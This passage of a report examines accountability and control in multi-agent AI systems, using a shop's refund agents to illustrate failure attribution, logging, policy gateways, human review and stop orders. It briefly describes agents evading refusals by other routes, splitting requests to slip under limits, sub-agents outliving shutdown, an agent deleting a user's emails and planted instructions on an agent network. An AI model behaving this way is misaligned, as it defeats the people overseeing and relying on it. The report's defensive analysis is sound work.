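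The experts needed about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their first answers, which they discussed until they agreed. The researchers then had language models, mainly GPT-4o, analyze each log by reading it all at once, reading it one step at a time, or repeatedly choosing the half that seemed to contain the error. Reading the whole log at once worked best for identifying the responsible agent, with 53.5% accuracy. Reading one step at a time worked best for finding the step where the error occurred, but was right in only 14.2% of cases.

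Accuracy has improved a lot since then. The table shows the percentages of correct agents and correct steps on the same collection. The short logs average about 9 steps and the long ones about 29.

| Method | Model | Short logs: agent / step | Long logs: agent / step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | – | 29.1 / 19.1 | 12.0 / 4.2 |
| Whole log at once (2025) | GPT-4o | 51.1 / 13.5 | 53.4 / 3.5 |
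| Step by step (2025) | GPT-4o | 26.0 / 15.3 | 32.8 / 8.8 |
| Error-propagation model (2026) | GPT-4o | 66.7 / 50.0 | 74.1 / 32.8 |
| BLADE (2026) | Jev | 66.7 / 54.0 | 58.6 / 31.0 |
| Direct prompt (2026) | Claude Opus 5 | 66.7 / 50.8 | 82.1 / 35.7 |

The fourth row comes from *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). Its method traces backwards from the final symptom through the steps that supplied information to it, then moves forward, marking where an error entered, spread or was corrected. It separately looks for loops in which agents made no progress, and finally uses a model to judge which repair would have made the task succeed. The method more than tripled GPT-4o's accuracy at identifying the step that caused the failure.

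The last row suggests that a newer model can do about as well without such machinery. That row comes from Zheng, Wu and colleagues' *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026). Their percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 short and 28 long logs, so a single long log changes a score by 3.6 percentage points and small differences between the rows mean little.

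Zheng and colleagues also found that small open models' internal activations contain more information about the faulty step than their answers do. A simple classifier trained on the activations of one such model, Qwen 7B, identified the faulty step in 47.6% of the short logs, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt. Investigators could use this approach only with models whose internals they can read.

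*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) explains why provenance alone can miss an error. In one of its examples, a program correctly computed that Braintree and Honolulu are the two birthplaces of US presidents that are farthest apart. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ended up in the final answer. A provenance record would correctly show that the answer came from the program's output, which was right. The shop's 4,800 is the same kind of error, because the orchestrator had received the correct 480.

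BLADE therefore checks how an agent used what it received. In tests on four sets of logs, adding these checks to a map of the dependencies between steps raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points. The map alone gave mixed results.

BLADE also found the right step in 31.0% of Magentic-One's natural failures, compared with 80.9% of the same system's failures with planted errors. The planted errors come from a newer collection, Who&When Pro. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the collection's builders insert one error into a successful run and keep the run only if it then fails. This makes the cause certain, but a planted error may be easier to spot than one an agent made itself. High scores on such tests are weak evidence of how well a tool will handle a company's real failures.

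Even the best of these tools misses the exact step in most long logs, but it can still narrow the search. In the 2025 tests, reading the whole log at once found the exact step in about 4% of long logs but came within five steps in 43%. All three methods also correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures overall. A company could reasonably use such a tool to decide which agent to improve first, but it would be a poor basis for deciding who was at fault in one customer's case.

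The shop's refund is easier to diagnose than the cases in these benchmarks, which are mostly open-ended research questions. Its trace has seven spans, and the fact that matters is a number. If each span records the amount as a field, a short program with no language model can find where 480 became 4,800.

A single log may also not be enough to tell whether the error was a fluke. Yan, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *InconLens* that the same agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next with identical input. The five developers they interviewed wanted to compare several runs of a task at key stages and then look at the raw logs. The shop could rerun the refund in a safe copy of the system, perhaps a hundred times, and count how often the decimal error recurs.

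### From a cause to a person

Investigators who agree on every fact in a trace can still disagree about which agent was responsible. Suppose the shop had told a checking agent to compare every refund with the order total, and the agent let a $4,800 refund through. By Zhang and colleagues' definition, the orchestrator made the decisive error, because its error came first and correcting it would have prevented the payment. Chen and colleagues instead place the failure where the last chance of recovery was missed. If a later agent had an explicit duty to catch the error, as the checking agent did here, they assign the failure to that agent.

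Both rules are sensible, but they point to different teams. The log contains the orchestrator's request and the checker's approval, but investigators can't tell from it which of them should count. Someone has to decide beforehand which component should catch which error, and write that down where investigators will find it.

To trace an agent's name, such as "orchestrator, version 14", to a person, the shop also needs a registry entry with a current owner and a record of who approved that version. If the agent belongs to the courier, the shop needs the courier's cooperation, and who is legally responsible is a separate question.

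If an organisation has assigned duties in advance, complete and truthful logs make accountability possible for actions inside it, but they don't create accountability by themselves.

### Privacy, volume and cost

The information that helps most in finding a cause is also the most sensitive. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' inputs from their traces, their best method for fixed traces found the right step in 19% of cases instead of 30%. At the shop, those inputs would include customers' addresses and complaints, and might include delegation tokens that were still valid.

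The shop could keep order numbers, amounts, agent versions and span IDs in every trace, and store the full text separately, where fewer people can read it and it is deleted sooner. It should remove tokens before writing anything to the log. Deleting a customer's data would break a hash chain that contained it, so the chain should contain only a hash of the text. The program should add a random number to the text before hashing it, because otherwise someone could guess an address and check the guess against the hash. The shop can later delete the text and the random number without breaking the chain.

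Volume grows faster than the work does, because many agents send the whole conversation to the model again at every step. If each step adds 500 tokens, a conversation of 100 steps contains 50,000 tokens. A log that stores the full input of every step contains

500 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 2,525,000 tokens

or about 50 times as much. Storing each message once and referring to it by ID avoids most of this. Too many small entries cause trouble as well. Greptime reports that OpenTelemetry stopped recording a separate event for each message because long conversations produced floods of events that were hard to search.

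Automatic diagnosis is becoming far cheaper than diagnosis by an expert. Guo and colleagues estimate that BLADE's model cost about $1.90 for all 1,228 failed runs in their tests, or less than a fifth of a cent each. An expert takes 27 minutes per failure, so the shop would probably use a tool to sort its failures and save people's time for the ones that involved money.

### Logging duties in the EU's AI Act

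Article 12 of the EU's AI Act (2024) will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These logs must help people identify situations where the system may pose a risk and monitor how it operates. Under Articles 19 and 26, the system's provider and the organisation using it must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise.

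These duties don't apply yet. An amending law delayed them from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

Article 12 of the EU AI Act leaves most of the log design open. It doesn't require a hash chain or a trace ID that is kept when work passes from one company's agent to another's. It is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The default fields of an agent trace wouldn't give an investigator those people's names.

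Paying refunds isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so these articles wouldn't require the shop to log its refund agents. They probably would require logging if the shop used agents to decide which customers may buy on credit. For refunds, the shop has to choose its own retention period, and it should keep the traces at least as long as a customer or the bank can dispute a payment.

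## Refusing, holding and stopping an action

A trace can show how $4,800 left the shop's account, but by then the money has gone. To intervene earlier, the shop needs to be able to refuse a request before anything happens, hold it until a person decides, or stop work that is under way. When work is stopped, some of its effects may already have occurred.

The 1975 security principle of complete mediation requires a system to check every access to every object for authority, including during start-up, recovery and shutdown. It also discourages designers from saving time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because authority may have changed since then. A service that accepts an access token until it expires reuses an earlier check in this way, which matters most when somebody is trying to stop an agent.

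### Three places for the same rule

The shop can write "no automatic refunds above $500" into the agent's instructions, into the software around the agent, or into a gateway outside it.

| Place | What the rule can take into account | Who can change it | What happens when it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's instructions | Everything in the model's context, including the conversation | Whoever edits the instructions and, in effect, anyone whose text misleads the model | The request goes through, usually without a warning |
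| Software around the agent | The proposed action and the conversation | The agent's developers, and the agent itself if it can alter its own software | Depends on the code: an error may skip the check or halt the agent |
| Gateway | The request, its token and any records the gateway can look up | Whoever runs the gateway, ideally a different team | Everything passes or nothing does, depending on the settings |

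Instructions to the model are the easiest rules to write. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) counts 14 policy layers in products on the market, 5 of which rely on the model to obey its instructions. End users can rarely set anything stronger, but developers can use software that enforces rules exactly.

Adding a rule to a model's instructions can increase violations. *SOCpilot* (2026) covers models that help security teams respond to incidents. The same policy text raised the share of runs with a violation from 36% to 87% for a Claude model and lowered it from 54% to 47% for a GPT model. Those figures come from one set of prompts, so they can't be used to rank the models. Enforcing the policy on the finished plan gave stable results with both models.

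A check in the surrounding software can use the conversation without relying on the agent's own judgement. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), a second model reads the whole conversation before any call that changes a record, then either passes the call or blocks it and reports the missing step to the agent. This check caught most violations while blocking about half as many calls as checks that looked only at a call's arguments. But a customer's message could mislead both models.

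A gateway with fixed rules can't be persuaded to allow an action, and it need not be slow. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one such gateway, FORGE, and tests it on customer-service tasks, including refunds. With 32 agents running at once, the median decision took 0.19 milliseconds on the server. Looking up an order in a database would take extra time, but a customer would hardly notice.

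Fixed rules work only if someone writes them correctly. *NOMOS* (2026) warns that an enforcement layer without judgement carries out a faulty rule exactly as written. If an employee wants a $500 refund limit and enters 50,000, in cents, in a field that expects dollars, the gateway will pass a refund of $50,000.

A gateway also has to be the only route to the systems behind it. Microsoft advises builders to enforce boundaries in the network, for example by letting specialised agents connect only to the orchestrator. The shop can configure its network so that only the payments service can reach the bank.

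### The refund at the gateway

Suppose the shop puts a gateway in front of its payments service. A refund request then goes through these steps.

1. The payments agent sends the order number, the amount, a refund reference and its delegation token.
2. The gateway checks that the token is genuine, current and meant for this service, and that the sender is the agent it names.
3. To check the principal, the gateway looks up order 2206 and confirms that it belongs to the customer named in the token.
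4. To check the delegation, it confirms that the token permits refunds on that order.
5. It compares the amount with the order total, less any earlier refunds, and refuses anything higher.
6. It passes amounts up to $500 to the payments service and holds larger ones for a member of staff.

The $480 refund passes, and the faulty request for $4,800 fails at step 5. Without the order total, the gateway would have held the $4,800 request, and the shop would have relied on an employee to spot the mistake. The gateway should refuse requests that can't be right, so that employees review only those that are large but plausible, such as an $800 refund on an $800 order.

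Approval of the held request must apply only to this order and this amount, or an agent could get $800 approved and then send a different request. Once the request is approved, the authorisation server issues a token for that one refund, based on the employee's limit. The gateway then repeats its checks, in case the return's status has changed. If nobody answers within a day, the request should lapse.

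An agent may keep trying after a refusal. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, turned down several permission requests, but the agent carried on by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the boundary. Similarly, an agent that can't get an $800 refund approved might request $400 twice. Each request is within the $500 limit and together they don't exceed the order total, so all six steps would let them through. To prevent this, the gateway has to apply the limit to the sum of the refunds on an order.

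Skipped steps are harder to catch than forbidden actions. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) point out in *PolicyGuide* that customer-service agents also break policy by skipping required steps, such as confirming a customer's identity. Their design turns the policy into a map of the whole procedure and checks the agent's position on it after each message from the customer. A simple gateway can achieve part of this by refusing any refund request that lacks a depot scan.

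### Failing open and failing closed

If the order database goes down, the gateway can't complete steps 3 and 5. It fails open if it lets requests through anyway, and fails closed if it refuses them.

Security engineers have long preferred systems that deny access by default, partly because people notice wrongful refusals sooner than wrongful approvals. Customers complain within hours if a gateway wrongly refuses refunds, but they have little reason to report one that grants refunds it shouldn't, so that fault can last for months.

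*Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) separates safety properties, such as "no agent invests money before another has calculated the risk", from liveness properties, such as "every user eventually gets a response". A gateway that fails closed preserves safety but gives up liveness. That is the right choice for refunds, which can wait an hour, but not for a question about opening hours. The shop could also hold refunds during a fault instead of refusing them, provided staff can handle the backlog.

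Circuit breakers and rate limits limit the damage while a fault lasts. A circuit breaker counts failures and cuts off a component after, say, five in a row. It waits a minute, lets one request through as a test, and reconnects the component if the request succeeds. Microsoft recommends circuit breakers to keep failures from spreading between agents. But a breaker that counts errors would not have tripped on the $4,800 refund, because the payment went through without an error. The shop needs another breaker that trips on the amount refunded, for example when refunds exceed $5,000 in an hour. A rate limit caps how many requests an agent can make in a given time, whether or not anything looks wrong.

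### A documented gate for finished work

*Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (Nguyen and Tran, 2026) describes a working system that holds an agent's claim to have finished a task. The agent can only propose that the task is complete, and a separate verifier decides. The verifier accepts the claim if it meets all 11 conditions, which include sufficient evidence, up-to-date information, a clear owner and no outstanding veto. If anything is missing or ambiguous, the verifier withholds acceptance. A blocked task can return to the verifier only after someone has taken charge of the repair and named the next step.

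The verifier can read the work but not change it. If it could fix a fault without reporting it and then approve the result, the record would no longer show checking and repair as separate steps.

Nguyen and Tran report that 1,791 of 1,800 verification events with a known outcome (99.5%) ended in success. They describe this as an accounting figure, and it is weak evidence about real work because only 17 of all 1,801 events, including one without an outcome, came from production. The other 1,784 were tests or other non-production activity, and 1,762 of the 1,801 came from a single burst of reporting. The verifier passed 9 of the production events and blocked 8.

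The records don't show whether those eight blocks were correct, because the system logged only a generic reason for each. Nguyen and Tran also state that they ran no comparison without the gate, had no real rollbacks to study, and couldn't measure delay or cost. The study shows that such a gate can run and leave a usable record, but not that it prevents failures.

A second, rule-based checker ran alongside but had no power to block claims. It flagged 518 claims as blocked or risky, and only 2 of those flags were right. Nguyen and Tran were sensible to keep it advisory, since it would otherwise have held up 516 claims unnecessarily.

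For the shop, this kind of gate would also come too late. The payments agent reports completion only after paying, so the verifier could keep the orchestrator from telling the customer that everything was in order, but the payment would already have been made. Actions that are hard to reverse need a check before they happen.

### How well people review requests

Holding a request helps only if the person who receives it reviews it properly. The best evidence comes from human review of code written by agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 repeat reviewers through 11,429 reviews. As they gained experience with agents' code, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their line-by-line comments fell by 22%. Reviews also took 3.5 times as long to arrive, which suggests requests were piling up.

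Habit under a growing workload explains the rise in approval of the agents' code better than improvement in the code does. Approval rose with each reviewer's experience and not with calendar time, the proposed changes didn't get smaller, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell. However, approval rates don't measure how many faulty changes got through, and some reviewers may have learned, correctly, which changes were safe.

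*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the action's effect clear (a few cases involved both). One prompt was for permission to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but can run any code in that file. The collection contains only mishaps, so it can't show how often review works.

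Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when they were short of time. A product that offers broader permissions after repeated approvals, on the assumption that they show trust, may be responding to fatigue instead.

The shop can limit how much each reviewer has to check. If it holds 240 refunds a day and a proper check takes three minutes, the work takes 12 hours, and one employee working an eight-hour day will skimp on it. Reid and colleagues recommend a maximum load for each reviewer. When requests exceed that maximum, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. Cheap, reversible actions can go through automatic rules instead. A model can also review actions automatically, but *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports that,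 in a benchmark, such systems missed some attempts to exceed permissions when the prompts were deliberately ambiguous.

Showing the combined effect of an agent's actions can also improve the approval screen. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compares four screen designs. The simplest shows only the request, while the fullest adds the action's details, the policy and the agent's earlier actions, organised around their combined consequences. If an agent requests two $400 refunds on the same order, the second looks harmless on the simplest screen. A screen with the message "this brings refunds on order 2206 to $800; staff must approve totals above $500" alerts the employee to the problem.

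The shop can also test its reviewers by planting errors among the real requests, as Reid and colleagues suggest. If staff catch 14 of 20 planted errors, the shop should expect roughly three in ten similar errors to get through, and it shouldn't rely on approval alone to protect large payments.

### Why a stop order takes time

The operating system can stop a single program by ending its process, but a multi-agent system has no single process to end. Suppose the courier's agent starts reporting every parcel as delivered, and the shop begins refunding goods it never got back. Each request is for less than $500 on the customer's own order, so the gateway lets it through. When staff notice, 120 requests are waiting in the queue, and the payments agents handle four a second.

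If staff only block new messages, the agents continue for 30 seconds (120 ÷ 4) and pay all 120 refunds, which total $9,000 at an average of $75 each.

Permissions can last much longer. Suppose the payments agents share a general refund token that is valid for 15 minutes, and the payments service checks only its signature and expiry time. Staff can cancel the token at the authorisation server, but the payments service will keep accepting it until it expires. A forgotten copy of the agent with its own supply of requests could continue at the same rate for up to 900 seconds and issue 3,600 refunds, worth $270,000.

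Tokens that each cover one order would prevent most of this. Tokens that last one minute would too, since they would leave time for only 240 refunds, but the authorisation server would have to issue 15 times as many. The payments service could instead check every token with the authorisation server, but it would then depend on that server and have to either accept unchecked tokens or refuse them all when the server was down. A rate limit helps with any kind of token. At ten refunds a minute, the agents would pay only 5 refunds in the first 30 seconds and 150 in 15 minutes. The shop would have to raise the limit after a busy holiday season, when many genuine refund requests arrive at once.

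| Order from staff | What it ends | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the orchestrator | New plans and instructions | Queued requests, agents already at work and their sub-agents |
| Block new messages | Growth of the queue | The 120 requests already waiting |
| Pause the payments agents | Work on the queue | Other copies, and the same queue once the agents resume |
| Cancel the tokens | Requests to services that check for cancellation | Requests to services that check only the expiry date |
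| Refuse all refunds at the payments service | Every later payment through that service | Payments the bank has already accepted |

The last order is the most effective because it applies at the final step before the money leaves, whatever the state of the queue, the tokens or the agents. In the notation that Allegrini and colleagues use, a perfect stop would satisfy

AG(stop → AG ¬payment)

where AG means "at every point in every possible run" and ¬ means "no". Once anyone gives the stop order, no payment ever follows. Blocking new messages clearly fails this test. Refusing refunds at the payments service passes it for new payments, but not if "payment" includes transfers that the bank is still processing.

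When staff block refunds, the payments agents will treat each refusal as a failure, and the queue will offer the requests again. If staff lift the block without clearing the queue, the agents will pay the same unjustified refunds. Staff therefore need to set the waiting requests aside and sort them before lifting the block.

### Cancelling delegated work

The shop will also want to cancel the questions it has sent to the courier's agent. Under the A2A specification, the receiving agent tries to cancel a task when asked, but success is not guaranteed. The task may already have finished, or the agent may be unable to interrupt it at that stage. If the agent follows the specification, the shop can count only on a reply with either the task's new state or an error.

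Like every A2A task state, "canceled" is only the courier agent's own report. It doesn't undo anything the agent did before the cancellation request arrived, and it doesn't prove that other agents have stopped working on parts of the task. The shop also has to revoke any credentials it supplied, because canceling the task doesn't withdraw them.

A similar problem arises inside the shop when an orchestrator sends work to several agents and waits a fixed time for them to finish. When the time runs out, the orchestrator stops waiting, but the agents may keep working. A slow agent may still issue a refund after the orchestrator has stopped waiting for it and tried something else.

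Reid and colleagues describe sub-agents that keep running, unseen, after someone has shut down the agent that started them. They recommend recursive shutdown, in which an orchestrator passes the stop signal to its sub-agents. A crashed orchestrator can't send that signal, so they also recommend time limits after which agents shut themselves down, and caps on how many sub-agents can run and the resources they can use. They say that checking permissions only at the start isn't enough in long chains, where withdrawing a permission must also interrupt agents in the middle of a task.

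An abrupt stop can do harm too. Killing a payments agent in the middle of a refund, like a crash, leaves it unclear whether the customer has the money. It is usually better to let the agent finish the current refund and start no others, which at this speed takes a fraction of a second. But an agent that is deleting files should stop at once. Reid and colleagues mention that Meta's alignment director, by her own account, watched her OpenClaw agent delete all her emails.

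The shop can rehearse a stop to find out how long it takes. In a safe copy of the system, staff fill the queue with 120 dummy refunds, start a few sub-agents, give the stop order and count the payments that still go through. They should repeat the test with the orchestrator already crashed, since that is one of the more likely times for someone to need the stop switch.

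## Accountability when agents belong to different organisations

Suppose a customer's $480 order is late. The shop's orchestrator queries the courier's agent, which returns the status "lost", and the payments agent refunds the customer. Two days later the courier delivers the parcel, so the customer has both the goods and the money. The refund passed every check at the gateway because it was below $500 and for the customer's own order. The wrong status came from the courier's agent, which the shop doesn't own and can't inspect or repair.

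### Tracing, answering and compensating

The shop can trace the error to the courier's answer, but accountability would also require somebody at the courier to explain that answer and repair the agent, which the shop cannot enforce with a trace. Legal liability is separate, because the courier owes the shop compensation only if the law or a contract requires it.

A company can be accountable without being liable. The courier's manager might explain the error and fix the agent even though the contract excludes compensation for wrong tracking information. A company can also be liable when nobody has traced the cause. If the contract makes the courier pay for every false report of a loss, the shop needs only the report and proof of the later delivery to claim compensation. The customer may also have to return the $480, since many legal systems require people to return money paid by mistake,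 but the shop may not want to pursue a customer over its courier's error.

An agent can't itself have obligations, and Reid and colleagues note that current legal doctrine traces harm to a principal who does and whom a victim can pursue. This approach fails if nobody is responsible for the agent, either because someone set it up to act on its own behalf or because it has kept running after losing its connection to its owner. They leave it to lawyers and lawmakers to decide whether such an agent should count as a legal person.

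### When the shop runs every agent

Reid and colleagues sort multi-agent systems into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. The tier depends on where an organisation chooses to deploy its agents, regardless of how capable the agents are.

In the first tier, one organisation governs every agent. The shop would be in this tier if it delivered parcels in its own vans and ran its own tracking agent. Even then, staff might trace a wrong answer to the tracking agent and find that no employee is responsible for that agent. Reid and colleagues call this a principal attribution failure and describe three causes. The agent may use an account that several principals share, it may serve several principals without recording whose task it is doing, or the identity system may not link it to a responsible person.

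The shop can fix all three by itself by giving each agent a lasting ID and a named owner, recording the principal for every task, and managing agents in the same access system as employees. According to Reid and colleagues, mature standards for this already exist.

They also suggest assigning accountability to roles in advance, so that it doesn't depend on finding one decisive mistake, which sometimes doesn't exist. Suppose the tracking agent reports a parcel as lost after 72 hours without a scan, and the payments agent refunds lost parcels immediately. Both rules are reasonable, but together they trigger a refund for every parcel that sits in a depot over a long holiday weekend. If the shop has made its head of refunds answerable for wrong refunds, she has to explain and correct these, even though each agent followed its rule.

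A shop that buys an agent from a supplier stays in the first tier, because Reid and colleagues treat the shop and its supplier as jointly deploying one agent. The shop leaves that tier if a customer uses their own agent to write the complaint, because the system then includes an agent that the shop doesn't govern. The customer can do this without telling anyone, so the shop may go on assuming that it is dealing with a person.

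### When the companies share rules

In the second tier, several organisations govern their own agents under common rules, which they either negotiate or accept from a platform. The shop and its courier belong in this tier if they have a contract that covers their agents.

Suppose the 72-hour rule now belongs to the courier, whose agent uses "lost" to mean "not scanned for 72 hours", while the shop's agent takes it to mean "will never arrive". Each agent applies its own company's definition correctly, and the message is valid. A common message format can require a status field, but the companies still have to agree on what each status means.

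The controls belong to different parties:

- The shop can ask for the date of the last scan and delay the refund.
- The shop and the courier can define "lost" in their contract, test their agents together, and agree whose reading prevails in a dispute.
- Whoever runs their shared infrastructure can enforce the message format and provide a place for joint tests.

Reid and colleagues also recommend clearance periods, during which either side can still cancel a transaction. A five-day period would have prevented this loss, since the parcel arrived after two days, but customers whose parcels really were lost would wait five days for their money.

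Without such a period, a company may be unable to reverse even its own agent's mistake. In an example from the same study, a buyer authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then lowers the limit during the negotiation to the $10,000 it intended. The agent checks its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The buyer caused the problem, but the seller can rely on the deal, and the buyer's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

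To settle such disputes, Reid and colleagues propose that each participant sign the records of its own agents' actions and that all participants share a tamper-evident log. If the courier had signed the report of the loss, the shop would not have to rely on its own copy of an unsigned message.

The companies could also arrange compensation in advance. Reid and colleagues cite *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan and colleagues, 2025) for commitment devices, which let agents make enforceable promises. One kind is a smart contract, a program that can transfer money automatically when a condition is met. The courier might deposit $1,000, and the program would pay the shop from it whenever a parcel reported lost was later delivered. But the program needs a trustworthy report of the delivery, and the courier would have a reason not to record it. The customer's confirmation would be better evidence,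 although a customer who has already received a refund may not want to give it.

### When there is no common authority

In the third tier, agents interact in an open environment with no shared governing body. Suppose the shop finds a cheap courier through a public registry and uses its agent without a contract. When the "lost" parcel turns up, the agent no longer responds at its old address. Its operator may already be offering the same service under a new name.

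Reid and colleagues attribute this failure to the fact that no one has the standing to issue identities to all agents. Commercial platforms can identify their own agents but have no reason to identify anyone else's, and people who run agents on their own machines have no platform to issue identities for them. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents. That is an average of 88 agents per person, so a large group of apparently independent agents may represent very few people.

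On its own, the shop can mainly limit its exposure, by refusing to deal with unknown agents, capping the amount that depends on an unknown agent's word, or giving its own agents narrower tasks. It still lacks a widely trusted issuer of agent identities, which no single company can supply. Reid and colleagues compare this gap with the one Let's Encrypt filled for websites by issuing free certificates automatically. They suggest that a government-funded standards body might do the same for agents, but none has taken on the role.

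For the false report of a loss, the tiers compare as follows.

| | One organisation governs every agent | Companies share rules | No common authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must explain | The employee responsible for the tracking agent | The courier's contact under the contract | The operator, if the shop can find it |
| Who must correct | The shop | The courier for its agent, both companies for the meaning of "lost" | The operator, though the shop can change only its own rules |
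| Who pays | The shop | Whichever company the contract specifies, or a court or arbitrator if it is silent | The shop in practice, even if the operator is liable |
| Records that settle it | The refund's trace and the registry entry with the owner's name | The courier's signed report, the scans and the contract | The shop's log and any credential the agent presented |

In the second column, no log can replace the contract. Perfect records would show that the courier's agent reported the parcel lost after 72 hours and that the shop paid at once, but not which company had agreed to bear the cost if the parcel turned up on the fifth day.

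### What public bodies and standards ask for

Five recent schemes address parts of this problem. Four are voluntary or only planned, and the legal force of China's standard is unclear.

| Scheme | Contribution | Status | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Guidance for organisations that deploy agents | In use since January 2026, updated in May | No, though existing law still applies |
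| NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative | Support for industry-led standards and protocols | Under way since February 2026 | No |
| China's standard for connecting agents | Seven sub-standards and a common identity system | Announced by June 2026 | Unclear |
| Estonia's agent identities | Digital identities for AI agents | A plan | No |
| Legal Context Protocol | Machine-readable terms, consent and dispute resolution | Published as an open standard | Adoption is voluntary, but accepted terms may bind as a contract |

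Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) comes closest to addressing the shop directly in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which is for organisations that build agents or use third-party ones. The framework requires humans to remain accountable but accepts that they can't continuously oversee every agent's work at scale. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the May update added practices and case studies on multi-agent systems and third-party agents. The update, Version 1.5, drew on feedback from more than 60 companies, according to MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026).

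Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance with the January version of the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. A shop in Singapore could therefore ignore the framework without breaking a rule and still be held accountable under other laws if its agent caused harm.

In the United States, NIST wants industry to develop standards that make agents trustworthy and able to work together. NIST announced the initiative on February 17, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation leads the work, according to Werner (2026) in *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative to Promote Secure, Interoperable Autonomous Systems*. The planned results include reference architectures, according to *NIST Launches Landmark AI Agent Standards Initiative* by Captain Compliance, a vendor.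 The related laboratory project on agent identity is still being planned. A NIST standard would bind the shop and its courier only if a law, a regulator or their contract required it.

China has gone further towards central identification. Its first national standard on connecting AI agents includes a "closed-loop system" with one identity management framework for all of them, according to Biometric Update, which cites the South China Morning Post. Chinese national standards can be mandatory or recommended, and the article doesn't specify which this one is. The article mentions Estonia's scheme only as a plan.

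The American Arbitration Association's Legal Context Protocol (LCP) is meant to record the terms, the governing law and the means of recourse, which logs, payment protocols and identity systems leave out. Before relying on the courier's agent, the shop's software could look up whether the courier accepts responsibility for false reports and where the two would settle a dispute. Any organisation with a web server can adopt the protocol, and its backers include Google and IBM. The association earns its income from resolving disputes, so it has an interest in the protocol's success.

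LCP could be most useful in the third tier, where the companies have never negotiated a contract. But the shop would still need to know whom to bring the claim against, and it would struggle to collect an arbitrator's award if the operator had disappeared.

### The case for compulsory registration

Governments could require operators to register, so that a victim always has someone to pursue. The main reason to make registration compulsory is that no participant can force the others to carry a verifiable identity. Reid and colleagues make this point in their account of the third tier, though they make no policy recommendations.

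1. Agents harm people and organisations outside the one that runs them.
2. The victims often can't identify the operator.
3. A legal duty to register would identify it.
4. The cost would be acceptable.

The first step is well supported. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked another company, Hugging Face. A risk assessment cited by Reid and colleagues documented 506 attempts on Moltbook within 72 hours to plant instructions for other agents to follow. These cases show that agents can cause harm across organisational boundaries, but not how often they do.

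How often victims can identify an agent's operator depends on the setting. A shop that has a contract with its courier knows who the courier is. Payments can also leave a record. Under Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, cardholders authorise an agent to buy for them, and the merchant and the banks can recognise that an agent made the purchase. Identifying the operator is much harder when agents on people's own machines deal with strangers and no payment provider or platform has checked who runs them.

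The third step is the weakest. A dishonest operator can leave out the registration number, copy someone else's or pretend the agent is a person. Reid and colleagues concede that nobody can enforce disclosure, because an undeclared agent can use the interface meant for humans, and capable agents increasingly defeat the tests designed to keep them out.

Supporters can reply that services would refuse unregistered agents, as the shop's payments service can. This would work where a service can require credentials, but not on public forums or shops' ordinary contact forms. Registration would therefore catch careless operators much more reliably than malicious ones. That could still be worthwhile, since a courier whose agent misuses the word "lost" is careless and has no reason to hide. Much of the disagreement about registration is about how much harm careless operators cause, and nobody has good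 figures on this.

### Costs, objections and a threshold

The cost depends first on what has to be registered. A public register of every agent would soon be out of date, because many sub-agents exist only briefly. It would be simpler to register operators, who unlike agents can explain what an agent did and pay for any damage, and to require each operator to keep a list of its own agents.

Even this could cost more than it recovers. Suppose 100,000 operators each spend $50 a year on registration, or $5 million in total. If the typical loss is $480, the register would have to lead to compensation in more than 10,400 cases a year where victims would otherwise get nothing, just to match that sum. If the duty covered only 2,000 operators whose agents can commit large amounts, at $500 each a year, the total would be $1 million. With typical losses of $50,000, 20 such cases a year would match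 it. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why the case for registration may differ between a hobbyist's assistant and a trading firm's agents. Compensation only moves money from operator to victim, so any gain to society would have to come from operators taking more care.

A threshold is therefore the best answer to the complaint that registration burdens small developers. It has to apply to the combined limits of all the agents an operator runs. If the law covered only agents that can each spend more than $10,000, an operator could run 20 agents with limits of $9,000 each and commit $180,000 without registering. Reid and colleagues describe a related concern about capability, that specialised agents may together become dangerous even if none crosses a risk threshold alone.

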